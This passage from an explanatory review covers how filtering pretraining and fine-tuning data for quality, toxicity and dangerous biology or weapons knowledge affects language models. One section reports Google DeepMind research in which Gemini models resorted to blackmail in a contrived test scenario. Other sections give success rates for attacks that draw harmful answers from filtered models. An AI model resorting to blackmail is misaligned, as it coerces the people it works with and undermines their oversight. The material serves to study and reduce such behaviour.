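$U$ is the number of different tokens and $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass. By this formula, tokens are worth about 97 percent as much on the second pass as on the first, and 38 percent as much on the sixteenth. The total never exceeds $16U$, however long training continues. In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model trained on 178 billion different tokens.

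Consider a developer with a raw crawl of 1,000 billion tokens. A strict filter leaves 20 billion and a loose one leaves 130 billion, close to the shares for DCLM-Baseline and RefinedWeb. Suppose that a fresh token is worth three raw tokens after the strict filter and two after the loose one. These two values are invented, and the formula gives the rest:

| Tokens in the training run | Strict filter | Loose filter | No filter |
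|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | **223** | 160 | 80 |
| 400 billion | 706 | **764** | 400 |
| 2,000 billion | 959 | **2,665** | 1,967 |
| 20,000 billion | 960 | 4,160 | **11,774** |

The table gives the value of each run in billions of fresh raw tokens. For the first entry, 80 billion tokens means four passes through 20 billion, so $R$ is 3 and $D'$ is 74.4 billion, which is then multiplied by three. The strict filter is best for the shortest run, the loose filter for the middle two, and no filter for the longest. Training on the strict set for more than 2,000 billion tokens adds almost nothing because the model has already seen it 100 times. In practice, the strict filter would probably do worse than the table suggests, because the formula doesn't account for harm from repetition. Some of the models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for 44 passes got worse partway through.

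Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured the same shift in models that learn to match images with captions. Their pool had 128 million pairs, and a popular filter kept the best tenth. When the model trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, training on the unfiltered pool worked better.

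They describe the usefulness of a group of examples by an exponent $b$, which sets how fast error falls with more data, and assume that it shrinks with each repeat:

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here $k$ is the number of earlier passes and $\tau$ is the number of repeats that halves the exponent. For the best tenth of the pairs, $b$ began at −0.18, and for the fourth-best tenth it began at −0.10. After about four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best tenth was when new. From these measurements, the researchers predicted that a developer should keep the top 10 percent for runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20 percent for up to 350 million and the top 30 percent beyond that. Actual training runs matched this pattern. The exact numbers probably don't apply to language models, because the image-text model studied here compares each image with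 many captions and gets more from a larger pool.

### Does filtering still pay in the largest runs?

Mohri and colleagues asked which data gives the best language model when computation is unlimited. They took samples of between 670 million and 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, repeating the data many times. On the smallest sample, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions for models with at least 330 million parameters. For the 15-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text never gave a lower loss than most of the filtered versions.

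The comparison put DCLM-Baseline at a disadvantage because it had only 14 million tokens, 2.1 percent of 670 million. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and the unfiltered text still gave better results.

They also added junk, some of it random strings of letters and some of it extra web pages with the words in random order. Both kinds harmed the smallest model. But a model with 330 million parameters performed better with the scrambled pages than without them, even when there were twice as many scrambled tokens as real ones. Scrambled text still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". A larger model can apparently learn from this and keep it separate from normal prose, while a small one lacks the capacity. In their mathematical model of this effect, tasks interfere only when the network is too small to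 represent them all.

Bad text of this kind resembles random label noise more than systematic error. Mohri and colleagues expect that any model trained on enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn the wrong answer. They searched Common Crawl for such errors in pages related to exam questions. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The imbalance was similar or larger in the other three subjects they checked.

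The larger the sample of web text, the more computation it took for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text. With a billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the smallest sample, but it needed about ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample. Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict a crossover at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current runs at about $5\times10^{26}$, or 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030. The prediction extrapolates from samples 24,000 times smaller than the full crawl, so it could be far off. It also leaves out later training stages and changes to the data mixture during training. Still, it gives no reason to stop filtering now, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when computation is limited.

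*TBDFiltering* (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 on 172 billion tokens from three web collections. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample of the same size. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tested what happens when good text runs out and has to be repeated. One pass through unfiltered web text beat 32 passes through DCLM-Baseline, although the paper suggests that a moderate filter with fewer repeats would probably beat both. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, overfit more to repeated data than ordinary models do, so a strict filter may hurt them more.

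Text is already scarce in many languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one web collection leaves only about 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. For such cases, they recommend filtering only noisy collections, repeating the text up to about four times and adding computer code. In their tests, replacing up to half of the training text with code did not lower average scores on language tasks.

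## Filtering toxic text and unwanted behaviour

Developers use quality filters to make a model more capable, but they filter insults, threats and obscenity out of web text mainly to stop the model from writing them. They may accept some loss of ability elsewhere, so it matters how large the loss is and which abilities it affects.

### How toxicity filters work

The simplest toxicity filter removes every page that contains a word from a list of forbidden words. The first version of C4 used this rule, and when Longpre and colleagues applied it in the Pretrainer's Guide, it removed 21 percent of the text. The rule ignores context, so it also deletes pages that use a listed word harmlessly.

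Most researchers now identify toxic text with a classifier, usually Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit. It was trained on online comments labelled by people, and it estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. A text that scores 0.7 is rated more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it isn't necessarily worse. Jigsaw recommends thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose.

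These classifiers systematically mistake some harmless text for toxic text. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of the labelled comments contain the word "gay" and 400 of those are abusive, compared with 5 percent of other comments. A classifier that used only this word would score all 1,000 at 0.4, and a threshold of 0.3 would remove the 600 harmless ones too. Real classifiers use the whole text but still associate the word with abuse to some extent. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for associations like this. Many toxic comments target minorities, and people who label comments often misjudge African-American English as toxic because they don't know the dialect.

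### Less toxic output, but worse recognition

Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 at five Perspective thresholds and trained a model on each version. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic text. To measure toxic output, they had each model continue a set of prompts many times and scored the results with Perspective. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model to tell offensive text from harmless text. The changes are relative to the model trained on all of C4:

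| Removed from C4 | Text left | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

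With the strictest filter, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic fell from 42 to 20 percent. But the model got worse at recognizing toxic text, mostly on two deliberately difficult sets of hateful messages. On the harder set, its score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is chance. This doesn't imply that a model trained without text on a dangerous subject would be bad at refusing questions about it, because telling an insult from a joke takes finer judgement than noticing that a question is about viruses.

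Scores on question answering, a task unrelated to toxicity, fell steadily as the toxicity filter got stricter. Each row is a single training run, but such a regular decline is unlikely to be due to chance. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have done worse because they had less training text. That probably explains little of the decline, because the strictest quality filter removed more text than any of these toxicity filters and still raised scores.

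The content of the deleted pages is a more likely cause. Toxic pages in C4 were on average 2.5 times as long as other pages, and the quality classifier rated them higher. Books, for example, are well edited but often contain swearing and sex. A toxicity filter therefore removes some of the best prose. Quality filters leave a larger share of toxic text in the mixture, and they raised toxic output by 7 to 11 percent. Longpre and colleagues recommend keeping toxic text in pretraining so that the model learns to recognise it, and dealing with toxic output later.

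### Who loses most

Filtering can also harm some groups of people more than others. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered C4 at much lower thresholds and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed every document with a toxicity score above 0.05, which left 22 percent of them. The model trained on the remaining documents predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. Its loss rose by 0.9 on the most toxic documents, as intended, but also by 0.17 on the least toxic.

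The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actors and actresses equally well, but the model trained on filtered text had higher loss on those about actresses. Loss also rose more on text about minority ethnic groups than on text about European Americans, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the comparison dialect. Even before filtering, only 0.07 percent of C4's documents were in African-American English, so the model had few other examples to learn from.

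Loss can also understate this kind of harm. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit for filters that check a model's output and block some of it. If such a filter lets through any given text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens rises by at most

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

If a biased filter blocks 99 percent of texts about actresses, the system could write about them up to 100 times less often, but the per-token loss on a 100-token text about an actress would rise by no more than 0.046. The proof doesn't cover filters on training data, but Welbl and colleagues expect a similar problem there, so a developer should also check what a filtered model writes.

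Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But after strong filtering, most of the outputs that Perspective still rated as very likely to be toxic were false alarms. With the strictest filter, 30 percent of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower this score would mostly suppress harmless text. Selecting among the unfiltered model's outputs, which requires no retraining, gave lower toxicity scores than the strictest training filter. This method took up to four outputs and kept one that a second classifier rated harmless.

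Methods applied after pretraining can have the same bias. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on harmless comments or steered it with a classifier as it wrote. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. With another at full strength, the model's perplexity on African-American English was almost 400 times its perplexity on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English, up from three times. All these methods learn from the same kind of labels, so a developer who switches between them without improving the labels will probably keep the bias.

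### The image filter that removed women

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions in the training set for DALL·E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions. OpenAI set the thresholds for high recall, to catch as many of these images as possible, reasoning that it could teach a model more later but would struggle to make it forget. The filters removed about 5 percent of the training set, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

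To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, one on the full set and one on the filtered set. Asked for "a ceo", the model trained on the full set produced more men than women, and the one trained on the filtered set produced almost only men. This happened because filtering had made the word "woman" 14 percent less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6 percent less frequent. OpenAI suspected that filtering affected women more because the original collection showed them in sexualised contexts more often and because the classifiers were biased.

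OpenAI corrected this by giving the remaining images different weights in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, and weighted each image by

$$w = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{filtered}\mid\text{image})}$$

In OpenAI's example, half the images are of cats and half are of dogs, and a filter removes 50 percent of the cat images and 75 percent of the dog images. Dogs then make up a third of what remains. The classifier gives each dog image a 0.6 probability of coming from the unfiltered set, so its weight is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each cat image has a weight of 0.75. Each dog image therefore counts twice as much as each cat image, which restores the original balance.

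With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1 percent of their original values. The classifier had to be fairly crude for this to work, because an accurate one would have learned the filter's rule. Reweighting can't restore a kind of image that the filter removed entirely, and it doesn't correct bias in the original collection. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers the next model, again mentions bias that the filtering classifier may have learned about images of women.

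Here too, the amount of data removed was a poor predictor of how much the model got worse. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the training images, and people slightly preferred the pictures made by the model trained without them.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went beyond the advice to deal with toxicity later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, they asked whether including more toxic text in pretraining would make toxic behaviour easier to remove afterwards.

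Their reasoning starts from how networks store concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept $i$ by its entanglement,

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another (or its opposite). Pushing activations along an entangled direction changes other concepts as well. In a tiny network with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as it became more common. If toxicity is rare in a filtered collection, suppressing it later could therefore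 damage other abilities.

To test this in a real language model, they trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each share.

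They then examined the models with probes, simple classifiers that use the activations of one small component to predict whether a text is toxic. With 25 percent 4chan text, the probes were on average about one point more accurate than with none. More components also had highly accurate probes, which matters more because those are the components a developer would adjust to make the model less toxic.

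One of the methods they used to reduce toxicity was steering, which shifts the activations of 30 such components away from toxicity while the model writes. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, and DPO, a kind of fine-tuning that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares clean training text with text that is 10 percent 4chan. Toxicity is the Perspective score from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), and loss is on ordinary web text:

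| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 4chan | RTP, clean | RTP, 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
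| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With any of the treatments, it was less toxic. But steering at a given strength also raised its loss more than the clean model's, so it is fairer to compare models with similar losses. On ToxiGen, even with weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss was much lower. On RTP, the 4chan model with medium steering had about the same toxicity and loss as the clean model with strong steering. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's perplexity by more than 80 percent.

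With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10 percent 4chan text. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. For fine-tuning and DPO, the best share was between 10 and 15 percent. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, 38.5 percent of the attacks succeeded on the 4chan model and 46 percent on the clean one. With 200 prompts per model, this difference could be due to chance.

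The 4chan text had little measurable effect on general ability. These models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the 4chan posts replaced clean text. The average over eight benchmarks was 51 or 52 percent at every share of 4chan text. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 31.2 percent with no 4chan text to 32.8 percent at a share of 20 percent, then fell to 31.4 percent at 25 percent. Because these MMLU scores are close to chance, the rise is weak evidence that toxic text helps.

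### Would a larger model benefit too?

Li and colleagues recommend finding the best share of toxic data by experiment for each model. Their figure of 10 percent is not a reliable guide, partly because large collections already contain a lot of toxic text. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.6 percent of C4's documents are toxic. If the same share of tokens were toxic in a collection of 10 trillion, it would have about 60 billion toxic tokens, more than twice the size of the largest training set in the experiment. If a model needs a certain number of examples to form a clear concept of toxicity, one trained on that collection would get them without any additions. If the share of toxic text matters more, it might not. The experiment can't show which matters more because the number and share of toxic examples rose together.

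The effect of model size is also uncertain. A larger model has more dimensions, which should reduce the overlap between concepts, but it also learns more concepts. Since Perspective scored all the output, it is unclear whether the steered models avoided abuse or just avoided dialects and mentions of identities that Perspective tends to flag.

The experiment also differed from filtering as developers usually do it. Li and colleagues added posts from one notorious forum to cleaned text, whereas a developer who doesn't filter for toxicity keeps a mixture of novels, arguments and abuse. Their result is a good reason to measure toxicity after fine-tuning as well as before, but it doesn't show that developers of large models should add toxic text.

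### Marking or rewriting instead of deleting

A developer can also keep toxic text and mark it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored every sentence in a training set with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence, along with the markers. To generate text later, the software supplied the "good" marker, and the model continued in the style that had followed this marker in training.

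The classifier gave the ordinary model's output an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for the model trained with markers. The model trained with markers did about as well as the ordinary one on language tasks, and had a better balance of low toxicity and general ability than a model trained on filtered text. Filtering removed whole documents with a poor average score, including their harmless sentences, while marking kept all the text. Filtering beat marking in one test, which measured how well code followed a style guide. Adding the markers only in a later round of fine-tuning worked much less well than using them from the start.

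These models had only 124 million parameters. In the larger models of Li and colleagues, two other ways of labelling toxic text lowered the ToxiGen score from 41 to about 20, but the RTP score only from 31 to about 29.

Rewriting keeps the facts in a harmful page but changes how it presents them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to add context and explain what was wrong. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens. The researchers also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and inserted a tag into harmful passages so that software could steer the model away from text likely to produce the tag.

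Together with filtering, these measures cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful output from a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall, but the model refused some harmless requests. The figures are for all the measures combined, so the effect of rewriting alone can't be determined from them. Rewriting also takes far more computation than deleting, and the rewriting model may introduce errors.

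### When deleting examples doesn't remove a trait

Developers also filter fine-tuning data to remove unwanted behaviour. Much of this data consists of prompts with answers written by another model, called the teacher. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most safety-related traits of its Gemini models come from pretraining combined with this kind of fine-tuning, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), rather than from later reinforcement learning. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* reported that simply deleting the answers that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly badly.

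The team studied three traits in Gemini: expressing distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, expressing doubt that the year was 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. To find the source of these traits, the team fine-tuned copies of a Gemini 3 Flash model that had only been pretrained. The copies were trained on the same 10,000 prompts, taken from the training data of the open model Olmo 3, with answers from different teachers.

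The blackmail and the confusion about dates persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared when they came from the Olmo data or from two Chinese models. These two traits therefore came mainly from the teacher's answers. Distress fell with the new prompts, whichever teacher wrote the answers.

The team then picked out the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the confusion about dates, and doing the reverse removed it. But deleting the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the others hardly changed the confusion. The same happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play.

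The team had started with seven hypotheses about why filters fail, and the tests count against some of them:

| Hypothesis | Evidence for blackmail and date confusion |
|---|---|
| Mild examples slip past the filter and teach the full trait | Still possible |
| Text from the teacher passes on its traits even when the text is unrelated to them | Unlikely, as teacher and student had different starting weights |
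| Pretraining taught the model a "Gemini" character, which fine-tuning brings out | Unlikely in its simple form, as the traits responded differently |
| The remaining answers suggest a character that would have the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the right behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely, as the result depended on the answers |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, whatever the answers | Unlikely, for the same reason |
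| Pretraining fixed the trait for good | Ruled out, as other teachers' answers removed it |

The second hypothesis comes from *Subliminal Learning*, in which Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a model on number sequences written by a teacher model that liked owls. The trained model came to prefer owls too, but only when it and the teacher had the same base model.

Under both remaining explanations, the trait can spread from examples the filter would not flag. More than 9,000 Gemini answers were left after the deletion, and nothing in the data showed the model a better way to handle dates, whereas Olmo's answers did. A developer who finds an unwanted trait may therefore do better to replace the offending answers than to delete them.

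The results are preliminary. The blackmail scores were noisy, and the original Olmo model may have avoided blackmail only because it rarely noticed the opportunity. Blackmail was also easier to bring back than confusion about dates. It increased when Gemini's answers were used for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all requests that one of the models had refused.

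## Filtering documents about dangerous subjects

Filters seem to work better against dangerous knowledge than against toxic behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can pick up rudeness from many kinds of text, but can learn how a particular virus spreads between hosts only from the few documents that explain it. They attacked two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on ordinary text and one on text without toxic and harmful pages. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into giving harmful answers, and it was much easier to mislead with prompts that included examples of such answers.

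If only a few documents cover a dangerous subject, a developer can delete them with little expected loss to the model's other abilities. Three groups have tested this by training models with and without the dangerous material. In all three tests, the models trained without it were worse at the dangerous subject, but the groups measured the effect on other abilities much less consistently.

### A keyword list and a classifier

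In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning the biology that WMDP-Bio tests. They started from scientific papers that WMDP's makers had collected, including those the exam questions were based on. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out specialised terms from 15,231 of these papers and checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. The first stage of their filter flags every document that contains at least two of them.

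Most of the terms are technical, but the list also includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "vertebrate cells", so it catches a lot of ordinary biology. A classifier can review the flagged documents in a second stage. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents, including target papers, general biology papers and web pages that Llama had labelled. They also had a model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would recognise the subject outside scientific journals. The classifier scores each passage for how likely it is to cover the target subject, and the filter removes a document if any passage scores above 0.0105. The threshold is this low because the researchers preferred removing harmless documents to missing dangerous ones. Running both stages on all the data added less than 1 percent to the computation needed to train a model.

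On a test set of papers and web pages, the keyword list caught 98 percent of the target documents, with a precision of 44 percent. More than a third of the test documents were targets, so precision on ordinary web text is probably far lower. The list alone flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, but when the researchers added the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94 percent. The classifier therefore rated only about one in nine of the flagged documents as more likely than not to be a target, which gives a rough estimate of the list's precision on the pretraining data.

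The filter still made many mistakes with the classifier at its usual low threshold. Random samples of what the two stages removed include a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Deleting whole documents also discards harmless passages in correctly flagged documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tries to reduce this loss by filtering individual tokens.

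### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing or mid-training, were half web text and half instruction examples, academic papers and encyclopaedia articles. Their strong filter uses only the keyword list in both stages, and it removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the first and 9.36 percent in the second. Their weak filter also uses only the list in the first stage but adds the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96 percent. To keep the share of scientific text about the same, they replaced these documents with others that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. They also trained two models using the classifier in the first stage.

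By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, deleting 8.42 percent of 500 billion tokens at random raises the loss by only about 0.005, so a larger effect would have to come from which documents were missing. The table gives accuracy in percent. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both versions of WMDP-Bio, and the average covers the last four tests:

| Filter, first stage | Filter, second stage | WMDP-Bio, robust set | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
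|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| List | List (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| List | List and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

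On the cloze version, all four filtered models scored about the same as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, possibly because a model can rule out some options when they appear side by side.

Three of the four filtered models average higher than the unfiltered model on the general tests, but this is weak evidence of a gain because almost all of the difference comes from LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word. On the other three tests, the unfiltered model averages 59.0 percent and the filtered ones between 58.3 and 59.2. The LAMBADA scores are also unstable. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the unfiltered model scored 51.9 percent on LAMBADA instead of 47.1. Using that score would cut the weak filter's gain by about two thirds.

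MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The two largest falls, both about 1.7 points, were in the models that used the list alone in the second stage. A real loss is plausible there because most of the documents removed from that stage were scientific papers, and the list removed nearly twice as many as the list and classifier together. However, the researchers trained only one model per filter, and the scores show signs of noise. The model with the classifier in both stages scored a point lower than the one with the weak filter, even though adding the classifier in the first stage spares more harmless text. The experiment found no measurable change in general ability with the weak filter, and perhaps a small loss in MMLU with the strong one.

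Evidence is thinnest for ordinary biology, where filtering is most likely to do damage. O'Brien and colleagues tested it with MMLU's school and college biology questions, but published the scores only in a bar chart without numbers. They report that filtering caused no apparent net degradation, but only for abilities outside biology. MMLU has only about 450 questions on these two topics, so each score has a standard error of more than two points. A filter could modestly reduce a model's knowledge of ordinary biology without a detectable change in its score.

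The models were also fairly weak. The unfiltered one got 53 percent of the full WMDP-Bio exam right, compared with 72 percent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text. None of the models in the experiment had been fine-tuned to act as an assistant, so the tests could not show whether filtering would make a medical assistant's answers worse. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

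The researchers also added false biology to the second stage. A language model rewrote the dangerous papers in two ways, one with errors that a layperson wouldn't notice and one full of nonsense about cell parts. Neither version clearly improved on filtering alone, and the false documents often raised scores on WMDP-Bio. The researchers suspect that the text familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess. Replacing unwanted material therefore needs more care than deleting it, even though replacement worked better for the traits that Google DeepMind studied in Gemini.

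### Using information in the prompt

A model that never learned a subject may still be able to answer questions about it when given a relevant text. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a research paper. The models answered each question once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing when they answered from memory, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they had the abstract.

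So the filter removed facts but left the model most of its ability to understand a technical passage on the same subject. This fits the MMLU results, since a model that had lost much of its general knowledge of biology would probably have done poorly on the abstracts too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap exists because the best answers combine a model's knowledge from training with the text it is given.

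This is a weakness for safety, because someone could connect a filtered model to a search tool. The researchers point out that such a person could also read the documents directly, so the model might add little. But the same result means that filtering takes less away from legitimate users. A company that runs a filtered model on its own computers could give approved virologists access to a database of the missing papers and withhold it from everyone else. That doesn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and connect it to any database.

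### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Anthropic published a similar experiment in August 2025, in which Chen and colleagues filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried five kinds of classifier:

| Classifier | How it scores a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small language model that has trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text |
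| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules about what counts as harmful |
| Holdout loss | A comparison of how well two models predict the document, one of them specialised in weapons text |
| fastText | Words and word pairs, with weights learned from labelled examples |
| Named entities | How densely the document uses terms from a list of dangerous names |

The holdout-loss method relies on models predicting familiar kinds of text better than unfamiliar ones. If the specialised model finds a document much easier to predict than an ordinary model does, the document is probably about weapons.

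The researchers had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they generated some. For harmless text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For harmful text, a version of Claude without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP. They compared most of the classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

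The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned classifier on the whole pretraining collection because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on it would have cost too much. They also tested two combinations, one that added the prompted classifier as a second step and one that added the list of names.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch on data sets of equal size, replacing the documents that the filter removed with others. The added documents could hide a drop in performance that a developer without spare text would see.

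Using the fine-tuned classifier alone gave the best results. At the threshold the researchers chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent (each ± 0.4 points), so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. The effect was smaller than in the cloze test of *Deep Ignorance*, and the unfiltered model's accuracy was low to begin with.

Filtering at this threshold again produced no measurable change in harmless abilities. No test showed a significant drop, not even the chemistry and biology questions. The result looks somewhat better than it should, because Chen and colleagues chose the threshold after comparing several, which tends to favour a model that happened to do badly on WMDP and well on everything else. They also found that filtering too aggressively did the most harm to chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target.

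The mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others. A filter for weapons text should remove very little mathematics, and any real effect should grow as the filter gets stricter, so most of these changes are probably noise. A developer who had tried only one threshold might have concluded that removing weapons text improves or harms mathematics scores.

### Why the best classifier failed in use

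The prompted classifier had the best F1 score, but adding it gave the worst filter of the three. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on WMDP than the model trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The pretraining documents differ from the generated ones in the test. Harm may also be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples.

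The test was easier than filtering real data because every generated document directly answered one exam question, so a harmful one was about a hazardous subject from start to finish. A web collection also includes doctoral theses, patents and forum threads with a few useful paragraphs among pages of other material. A classifier can score almost perfectly on the generated documents and still miss documents like these. O'Brien and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they added real web pages to a test set made mostly from scientific papers, and their keyword list's precision fell from 58 to 44 percent.

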